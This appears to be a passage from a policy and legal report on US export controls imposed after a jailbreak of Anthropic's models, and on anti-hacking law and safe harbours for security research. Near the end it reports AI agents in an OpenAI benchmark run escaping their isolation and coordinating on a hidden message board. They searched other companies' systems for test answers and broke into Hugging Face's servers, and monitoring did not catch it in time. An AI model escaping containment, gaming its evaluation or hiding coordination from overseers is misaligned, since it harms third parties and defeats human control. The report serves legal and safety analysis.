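The government's best argument is that officials had one demonstration that the safeguards could fail, on a model anyone could use, and no quick way to find out what else the same method would unlock. A few days offline might have seemed a small disruption. But this argument supports a pause for Fable 5 much better than it supports the order, which also covered Mythos 5. Vetted defenders already had Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 gave them little they lacked. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that officials also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, which would explain why the order included it, but the government has published nothing to support that.

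### The replication test

Anthropic's main reply was that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. It gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, all identified the same vulnerabilities. For the single exploit demonstration, Anthropic tried eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the exploit.

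If this is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no cyber uplift (ability to attack beyond what other tools already provide), because anyone could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 and done the same work without a jailbreak or an account that a provider could close.

Anthropic ran the test on its own product during a dispute, and it hasn't published the prompts or the number of attempts. The Amazon task demanded so little that the result is easy to believe, but the test therefore doesn't rule out that the jailbreak would have worked on harder targets, where Fable 5 might have outperformed the others. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak leading to a harmful result.

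In calls with officials, Amodei argued more narrowly that this was a limited bypass rather than a general failure of the safeguards. The company also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It didn't object to the government having the power to block a release, but wanted that power to come from a statute with a fair and transparent process.

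### The letter from security professionals

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised a signed protest that weekend. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported more than 40 signatories by Sunday evening, and the number later rose to nearly 150. They included security executives and researchers from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia, who signed as individuals.

The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* acknowledged that Mythos-class models were "quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits", but said that other models were too and that many signatories used those models every day. The signatories regarded the ability that Amazon tested as a basic part of programming, because a model that can't recognize insecure code can't write secure code. They also thought that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so defenders who lost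 the best tools would lose time they needed for repairs, while attackers kept using the tools they had.

Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept for a vulnerability, but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. The government's public statements mostly lack this distinction. He also said that Fable 5 couldn't find all the security bugs in the Linux kernel if given the whole thing, and that Amazon wasn't claiming it could.

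The signatories disagreed about whether AI needs regulation at all. They wanted any regulation to involve scientific evaluations, democratic rule-making, time for companies to fix problems, and no more restriction than public safety requires.

Many of the signatories work for companies that sell security products or depend on these models, and they signed without having read Amazon's report. Moussouris, who had read it, also signed. She had served on the American expert group that renegotiated the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software. She thought Commerce was repeating the mistake of 2013 by using wording so broad that it caught defensive work.

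The order also drew criticism for its effect on allies. It cut off the European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because it kept the models from foreign governments just when allies were supposed to be using them for defence.

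### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. Co-founder Tom Brown dealt with Lutnick, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. About 200 firms were using Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month, but Glasswing's foreign members still had to wait for access. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

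Fable 5 stayed off, so the first users to regain access were those whose model had the fewest safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since they could check a list of infrastructure companies but not millions of customers.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for these and later models, and to report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson, who saw the letter for The New York Times, note that Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Two lawyers who had sued over the order complain in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter set no criteria for bringing the controls back and offered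 no hearing or appeal.

The technical fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic's description suggests she was at least partly right.

Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the government, because Kessler had named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks for Commerce. CAISI may have had other concerns in June, or reached its view only after further testing, but neither it nor BIS has publicly explained the difference between that assessment and the order.

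Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so that companies and governments could agree on which ones are urgent. The draft has four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it unlocks
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if the replication test is sound. It might score high on the last, because rewording a request takes no special knowledge. The scale would still need a rule for combining the scores, and much of the June dispute was about what that rule should be. Anthropic gave most weight to what the jailbreak had produced, while Sacks gave most weight to what the model could do without its safeguards.

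### Whether the law allowed it

Lutnick relied on two powers. One was Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most American controls on dual-use exports. This section lets Commerce control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power. The section's text, as reproduced by LegalFix, allows interim controls, such as telling a person that an export needs a licence. An is-informed letter fits that description well.

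The interim controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and identifying a technology involves a period for public comment, but there was none before 12 June. In a letter on 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Commerce could reply that interim controls would be useless in an emergency if they had to wait for public comment. That is a sensible reason for Congress to change the wording, but it is hard to find support for it in the current text.

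Lutnick's other power came from 15 CFR 744.22, a regulation meant to keep American products from foreign military intelligence. The countries it covers include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, along with the embargoed states. Under paragraph (b), BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will be used by, or diverted to, a military intelligence agency of one of these countries.

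In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown says that the models' reported hacking skills give this fear some factual basis, but it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The word "diverted" helps the government's case somewhat, since a Chinese agency could use an account registered in Germany. But the phrase "specific exports" does not easily cover every use by every foreigner.

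### Whether a model is "technology"

Both powers apply only if Anthropic was exporting something the law covers. The statute defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using a product, software or other technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model separately.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the easiest part to treat as technology. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped that rule that May. Customers never receive the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so a control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic, including people the company might need to fix the jailbreak.

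The models' answers reach the customer, and an answer that explains how to build a controlled attack tool might count as information necessary for developing that tool. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and never named a controlled product that their answers would help someone build. The theory is also weak support for a total ban, because most answers have nothing to do with hacking.

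Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations do mention "models" in their definition of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and was not written with AI in mind.

### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

This was the weakest part of the order. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies had relied on the opinions for years, and all three were still on the BIS website in June.

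The deemed export rule, which covers foreigners inside the United States, doesn't help the government much either. It requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item doesn't necessarily release the technology in it, and neither does potential access. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer but not the weights, the design or the source code.

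Commerce could point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model, access may release some of its technology. *Harvard Law Review* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. A model's answers reveal less, so it would be odd to treat them more strictly.

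In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending when the order ended. It suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked this power under existing law, but a court might give that inference little weight, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

The order had its best legal support where it applied to Anthropic's own staff, because an engineer who handles the weights plausibly does receive technology. That part of the order was also the most likely to slow down the repair.

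Sanctions law wouldn't have been an easy substitute. The Treasury already uses emergency economic powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute granting those powers exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### What a published rule would change

BIS has a more open way to act on new technology. The control list includes a holding category, 0Y521, for items not yet classified elsewhere. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in that category.

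Under a published control, every developer whose model met the description would face the same rule, and could test for that before release. In June, by contrast, an administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a threat because they fell below the level of Mythos, but gave no measure of that level. A published control would also make it easier for critics to point out that an open-weight model had already passed the threshold. It wouldn't settle the argument over remote access, because listing a model doesn't make using it on an American server an export if it wasn't one already.

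### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a product built on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. It argued that the order went beyond the export statute and asked the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access was restored, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce can therefore claim the same powers next time, and a company that receives such a letter will again have to decide within hours whether to obey.

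Kessler seemed comfortable with that. He told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. According to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), he also expected public rules for the whole industry and called the restrictions a step towards objective standards.

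Five senators asked for those standards on 3 August, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They asked for the legal authority for such orders, the criteria for imposing and lifting them, and how an affected company could submit technical evidence and appeal. They worried that customers who couldn't count on American models would switch to Chinese ones, and mentioned a Chinese laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after the June order. The share price is weak evidence that customers would switch, because it reflects investors' expectations and is affected by many other things.

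### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published its own draft export controls, which cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), exporters would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Depending on the final wording, an AI exploit finder might fall under the entries for models or agents.

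The Chinese draft is a public list that would apply to every exporter, whereas Lutnick's order was a private letter to one company. The draft also does not restrict remote use, which the American order was mainly meant to stop. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling access to foreign customers, which Anthropic had to stop doing. But it would need permission to install a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad, and the ministry already requires exporters to register such transfers in advance while it finishes the list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

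## Anti-hacking law and its exemptions for research

Unlike export controls, anti-hacking law mostly applies once somebody has entered a computer without permission. Some people think governments should rely on it instead of regulating hacking tools, however capable AI makes them.

### The case for punishing only misuse

An intrusion is wrong because the owner didn't agree to it, and nobody can tell from the tool whether the owner agreed. The exploit for the document library is the same code whether a volunteer runs it on her own laptop or a thief emails it to a hospital. A court judging a break-in can also examine the contract, the server logs and the defendant's messages.

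A ban on tools also deters most strongly the people who want to obey the law. A ransomware gang already risks long sentences for extortion, so another year or two for possessing an exploit kit changes little. The volunteer is committing no other crime, so the ban would be her main legal risk, and she might well stop writing exploits. This argument assumes that gangs can still get their tools. If a ban cut off their supply, it might be worth losing the volunteer's work.

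Rules about permission also continue to work as technology changes. Congress passed the main American anti-hacking statute in 1986, and it covers someone who breaks into a bank with an AI model as well as someone who does it by hand. By contrast, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had to rewrite their intrusion entries after four years.

A programmer who builds a tool to order for a gang, knowing what the gang plans, is an accomplice under ordinary criminal law, and hardly anyone objects to that. The dispute is about people who make or share a tool without a particular crime in mind. American federal law mostly doesn't criminalize this, while many European countries have a separate offence that might cover some of these people.

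### Unauthorised access in American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The Act covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Intentionally causing damage by sending code is a separate offence. Congress never defined "authorisation", so the courts have had to define it.

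The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. On 3 June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he hadn't broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), someone who may obtain information for one purpose doesn't commit this offence by obtaining it for another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) describes the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either has permission to enter a part of the system or doesn't.

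This helps researchers who already have an account on the system they are testing. A customer who uses her own account to look for flaws in a shopping site, and stays within the pages open to her, doesn't commit a federal crime just because the shop intended the account for shopping.

The Court didn't settle what counts as a gate, and Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that it also didn't explain how a wrongdoer must get around one. Suppose a patient logs in to a hospital website, changes the number at the end of her record's address from 1041 to 1042, and sees a stranger's record. No password stopped her, so she bypassed no gate if only technical barriers count. If the hospital's written terms also count, and they limit patients to their own records, she may have committed a crime. Prosecutors brought a similar case against Andrew Auernheimer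 over email addresses that he and an associate collected from AT&T by running through ID numbers. He was sentenced to 41 months in 2013, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because the trial had taken place in the wrong state, so the case didn't settle what counts as a gate.

With AI tools, courts must also decide who accessed a computer. On 4 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser can act for its users. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter that campaigns for legal protection of researchers, the judges held that when a user directs an agent to visit a site, the user accesses it and the toolmaker probably doesn't. They lifted Amazon's preliminary injunction but left Amazon free to pursue contract and other claims. The reasoning fits the case for punishing only misuse, because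 it puts responsibility on the person who gives the instruction, but it is harder to apply to an agent that exceeds its instructions.

### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The department's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. The researcher must also design the work to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make that kind of product or service safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet doesn't qualify.

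It isn't clear how much difference the policy made. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, the Justice Department's approach to cases probably isn't very different. *Policy Pulse* reports that Leonard Bailey, a department lawyer who helped create the policy, said in 2026 that the department had never been interested in prosecuting such research. If he is right, the main benefit is that researchers now have this in writing.

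Researchers can't rely on the policy very far, though, because a later administration can withdraw it without asking Congress, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer crime laws. In 2021 a newspaper reporter in Missouri found that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of its pages, which any browser can display. He warned the state and delayed his story until it had removed the pages. The governor still called for his prosecution, and the state police investigated. In February 2022 the county prosecutor declined to charge him.

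The policy also does not affect civil suits. A company can sue under the CFAA if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year, and the reasonable cost of investigating the intrusion counts toward that amount, so a company may be able to sue a researcher who damaged nothing.

Other civil claims don't depend on hacking. In July 2026 a federal judge in Georgia ordered the security firm Paradigm Shift Technology and a researcher to take down an article and code describing an exploit for older iPhone chips. Magnet Forensics, where the researcher had been a contractor, said the exploit came from its confidential work. Paradigm Shift said the research was independent. The judge found that Magnet would probably succeed on its trade-secret and contract claims. *Policy Pulse* notes that existing promises to researchers address anti-hacking laws and wouldn't help against such an order.

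Some private companies now have a firmer federal assurance for attacking computers than researchers have for testing them. On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted companies run offensive operations against foreign cybercriminal groups. Two officials must approve each operation, and each company must put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks the rules. *Policy Pulse* reports that the memorandum has no provision for good-faith research. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the memorandum purports to give the companies immunity from federal criminal charges but not from civil claims, which they could face if they hit an innocent party's server.

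### Copyright law and locked software

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. The law affects security researchers because software is usually copyrighted. If a manufacturer has encrypted the software in a router, a researcher may have to break the encryption before looking for flaws.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One of these covers good-faith security research on a device that the researcher acquired lawfully or has the owner's permission to test. An earlier version did not protect researchers who broke another law in the process. The Office dropped that condition in 2021, so breaking another law no longer also brings copyright liability. But many of these exemptions expire unless the Office renews them, as GitHub's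 *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) warns.

In 2024 the Copyright Office refused a new exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans breaking digital locks, for people who test the trustworthiness of AI systems, for example by trying to make a model produce biased or harmful answers. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the government on telecoms policy, had supported an exemption. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, replied that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the ban. A company can close a researcher's account, for example, without relying on copyright law. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security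 Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, an official at the Office, as saying the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

The Copyright Office's refusal to grant an exemption partly helped the researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning good news because the Office clarified that common AI research techniques don't by themselves violate Section 1201. Still, a model provider can ban a tester for breaking its terms of service, which a copyright exemption wouldn't have prevented.

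Petitions for the next round were due on 24 August 2026, and *Policy Pulse* noted that this round was the first chance to reargue the AI exemption. On 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office said in *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which faces a full review. If the Librarian agrees, the security research exemption will last until October 2030. The Office has sorted the contested renewal and the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and supporters' first comments are due on 7 December.

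Section 1201 also bans supplying tools designed primarily to break these locks, and the exemptions granted every three years don't apply to that ban. A researcher may therefore be allowed to break the router's encryption even though it is illegal to sell her a program for doing so.

### Laws against hacking tools

The main international rule on hacking tools is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001 and that about 80 countries have joined, including the United States. It requires members to criminalise making, selling, distributing or obtaining a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, if the person intends it to be used for such an offence. The article's second paragraph rules out liability when the purpose isn't criminal, such as authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

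According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters thought that covering only programs made exclusively for crime would make the offence almost impossible to prove, but they also didn't want to cover every program a criminal might use. They chose the word "primarily" as a compromise and expected it to exclude most dual-use tools. Countries can opt out of much of the article, and the United States did so for tools designed to damage data or disrupt systems.

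The UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, has almost the same offence in its Article 11, with the same exception for authorised testing. Another article encourages governments to recognise the work of security researchers, but only as far as domestic law allows. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and by late June 2026 it had three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. In both treaties the exception protects a tester's software, but not a researcher who uses it on someone else's server without permission.

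Britain's tool offence is broader. Section 3A, a later addition to the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, makes it an offence to make or supply an "article", which includes a program, intending someone to use it for hacking. It also makes it an offence to supply one "believing that it is likely" that someone will use it that way, even without intending it. The section has no express exception for authorised testing.

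Nearly every popular security tool has some criminal users, as its author knows. If "likely" meant that at least one of a million users would commit an offence, section 3A would cover most of the industry. The Crown Prosecution Service avoids this result by telling prosecutors to consider, among other things, whether the tool has a legitimate market and widespread lawful use. This approach is sensible, but like the Justice Department's policy, it depends on prosecutors' discretion.

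Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, added in 2007, punishes people who prepare a hacking offence by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. The head of a security company, a university lecturer and a Linux user complained to the Constitutional Court that the law threatened ordinary security work. In May 2009 the court declined to take up the complaints because none of the three faced a real risk of prosecution. The court said that a program suitable for crime falls under the section only if someone wrote or altered it with the intention of committing offences, and that this intention must show outwardly, for example in the program's design or in how its maker sells it.

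The security company also collected real malware from dubious sources to test its customers' defences. That software did have a criminal purpose, but the court said the company wasn't preparing an offence, because its customers had agreed to the tests. German law therefore makes roughly the same allowance as Article 6, although a decision not to hear a complaint doesn't bind other courts as a full judgment would.

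### Safe harbours for research without permission

An independent researcher often can't get permission in advance, because she doesn't yet know whether there is a flaw to report, and companies may ignore her request. Several countries have therefore created or proposed a safe harbour, which protects people from prosecution if they meet set conditions.

| Country | Who can use it | What they may do | Main conditions |
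| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgium (since 2023) | Anyone without fraudulent or harmful intent | Necessary and proportionate testing | Notify the owner and the national cyber centre within 24 hours, report fully within 72, and publish only with the centre's consent |
| Portugal (adopted 2025) | Anyone who seeks no gain beyond normal professional pay | Proportionate testing, but no phishing, malware, password theft or overloading of systems | Report at once to the owner and the authorities, and delete any data within ten days of the fix |
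| Latvia (draft, July 2026) | Anyone, on systems that the national cyber law regulates | Only what is necessary to identify, verify and report a flaw | Put no disproportionate burden on the system, and don't endanger it or its data |
| Britain (planned) | British nationals with a professional accreditation, currently about 300 people | Scanning of systems connected to the internet | Test in person, and stop on finding a flaw |

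Belgium and Portugal come closest to protecting ordinary independent research. Their conditions depend on how researchers behave, so researchers can mostly tell beforehand whether they will be protected. The Belgian deadlines are demanding for someone who does research at weekends, and the publication rule gives officials considerable power over what researchers can say.

Under Latvia's draft, a researcher's protection depends partly on what happens to the system. As *Policy Pulse* points out, a careful researcher could lose it because a fragile server crashed. The draft also leaves the criminal code unchanged, so researchers would depend on prosecutors and courts accepting the defence ministry's view that this kind of access isn't a crime. But it would require organisations to fix the flaws people report to them and stop them from using their own terms to narrow researchers' rights, both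 of which researchers have wanted elsewhere.

The British plan is much narrower. The government announced in May 2026 that it would amend the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill. People briefed on the details told The Record that the defence for researchers would cover only scanning, and that a researcher would have to stop as soon as she found a vulnerability (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). She couldn't confirm that the vulnerability was real or judge its severity, though system owners routinely ask for such proof before they act. Roughly 0.4% of the country's cybersecurity workforce would qualify. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, said that rules based on professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

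Officials reportedly worry that a broader defence would give malicious hackers legal cover. Industry representatives answer that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and haven't reported trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. The lack of such reports isn't strong evidence, but the British government hasn't produced an example of a criminal who escaped through such a defence. The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal.

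The proposal also seems out of date on AI. Accredited researchers would have to carry out tests themselves, and the government hasn't said whether running an AI agent counts as doing so. Industry figures in Computer Weekly argue that legal risk discourages British defenders from using AI capabilities that attackers already use.

Although British firms envy Germany's legal position, a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 in January 2024 after he investigated a fault for a client of the software company Modern Solution. He found the company's database password in readable form inside its program, used it, and discovered the data of about 700,000 shoppers. The company's careless handling of the password did not excuse him, because using it still got him past an access control.

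Later that year the justice ministry drafted an exemption for people who access a system to find a flaw and intend to report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office, BSI. The governing coalition collapsed within days. Its successor promised in 2025 to give researchers legal certainty. But in July 2026 the interior ministry proposed that BSI pass software vulnerabilities, including zero-days, to the foreign intelligence service, according to *Policy Pulse*. Under that proposal, researchers might hesitate to report flaws to BSI even if they were safe from prosecution, because spies could use the flaws before they were fixed.

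### Three people under these rules

In the United States, the developer of a model that finds flaws and writes exploits for them commits no CFAA offence by building or selling it, unless she conspires with a particular intruder or knowingly helps one. In Germany she is not liable if nothing about the model shows that she made it for crime, and the same is probably true wherever the law follows Article 6 closely. In Britain her liability also depends on what she believes about her customers. If a customer tells her he plans to rob a bank with the model, continuing to supply him could be an offence under section 3A.

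These rules handle specialised models better than export law does. A harness for turning bugs into exploits could need an export licence even if all its customers are hospitals, but it is lawful under Article 6 if its purpose is defence. Someone who retrains an open-weight model to write ransomware and advertises it on a criminal forum would be guilty in Britain, Germany and most countries that apply Article 6, but American prosecutors would usually need to link that person to an actual or planned crime.

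A tester with a contract has the safest position, as long as the customer had the right to give permission. In September 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its buildings as well as its networks. Sheriff's deputies found two of the firm's employees inside a county courthouse at night. The men showed their authorisation letter, but the sheriff maintained that the state couldn't authorise a break-in at a county building. They spent the night in jail and faced charges of burglary and possessing burglar's tools, which prosecutors dropped in January 2020. A similar problem can arise online when a company asks for a test of its website but a supplier owns the server. An accurate list of authorised targets matters more when an AI agent works through hundreds of addresses in an hour.

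For an independent researcher with no contract, the legal risk depends heavily on whose computer she uses. If she downloads the free document library and attacks it on her own laptop, she enters nobody else's system, so the access offences don't apply. AI has made this kind of research far more productive. OpenAI could look for flaws in the Linux kernel without permission from anyone who runs a Linux server. Testing a product with locked software is riskier because copyright law, a licence agreement or a trade-secret claim may apply.

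Live services are the hard case because a researcher can't test her own copy of a bank's website. If she goes past a login page without permission, she probably breaks the CFAA and has to rely on the Justice Department's policy. In Britain she commits an offence and must hope that prosecutors see no public interest in charging her. The Record describes a researcher who told a senior police officer that he had entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told him not to worry because prosecuting him would not be in the public interest. Professional insurance is hard to get when the work depends on prosecutors' discretion. In Belgium a researcher could go ahead under the conditions of the safe harbour and would know roughly what her legal position was.

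### Evidence that legal risk deters research

Researchers often say that legal risk affects their choices. The best-known figure comes from a working group in a process that NTIA began in 2015 to bring researchers and software companies together. The group surveyed 414 researchers, and 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. In 2020 the British trade body techUK and the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform of the Computer Misuse Act, surveyed security professionals and found that 80% worried about breaking the law when they researched vulnerabilities or investigated attackers.

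Neither survey used a random sample, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer. The British survey came from organisations that wanted the law changed. The American question was also about disclosing flaws, so a researcher who answered yes might still look for them and then publish them anonymously, sell them or tell nobody. This could leave the public worse off than if she had never looked.

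For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues asked companies for explicit permission to test their products, and looked at whether the response depended on who was asking. They also surveyed researchers about legal threats they had received and how these affected their work. The companies' responses are a useful check on the surveys because they show how easy it is to get permission, but they don't measure how many projects people never started.

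In 2024, the Copyright Office found too little evidence that Section 1201 had significantly deterred research on AI systems, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. That finding concerned one law and one kind of research, so it doesn't contradict the surveys, but it shows how little hard evidence the researchers had.

Legal risk very probably deters some useful security research, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Some of the better evidence comes from how people responded to a legal threat. In 2021 Germany's Christian Democratic party filed a criminal complaint against Lilith Wittmann, a researcher who had reported that its campaign app exposed personal data. The Chaos Computer Club, the country's best-known hacker association, announced that it would no longer report flaws to the party. The party apologised, and prosecutors later dropped the case because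 the data had been openly accessible. British industry bodies also say some firms move sensitive research to countries with clearer laws.

### When punishment comes too late

The main objection to relying on punishment is that AI can carry out an attack much faster than the police can investigate it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems and performed more than 17,000 recorded actions. Five days passed before OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own and had escaped from a test. OpenAI came forward voluntarily, which a criminal wouldn't do.

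Automation may also weaken deterrence. Suppose investigators can solve 100 break-ins a year. If there are 10,000, an attacker has a 1% chance of getting caught each time, but if AI raises the number to 100,000, the chance falls to 0.1%. Longer sentences can't easily make up for that. Nor can an order to prioritize such cases, like the one President Trump issued in June 2026, unless investigators also get more staff or better tools. This calculation slightly overstates the problem, because someone who attacks ten times as often also leaves more traces, and a single arrest can end thousands of attacks.

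Tool offences partly address this problem. Under section 3A or section 202c, police can arrest someone who has obtained an exploit kit for a planned attack but hasn't used it yet. But they need evidence of the person's intent, and they have to know about the person before the attack starts.

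## Who answers when a security agent leaves its authorised targets

To convict someone of hacking, prosecutors usually have to show that a person chose to enter a computer without permission. That is hard to show when an operator permits an autonomous agent to attack one target and, hours later, the agent breaks into another system whose owner has never heard of the test. Agents left their authorised targets in this way several times in 2026. One company may have built the model, another may have run the test, and a third may own the test range (the closed set of machines used for the test). It is quite possible that nobody at any of them wanted the break-in or knew about it.

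### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face began as a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running the ExploitGym benchmark on several models with reduced safeguards. It had tried to cut the models off from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' systems for test answers.

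Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they thought the grader would check how they got it, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't do.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face's account, as summarised in Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*, mentions a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. OpenAI later said its models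 had compromised four services in all, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage. But the people in charge didn't know about the message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

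### Anthropic's evaluation runs

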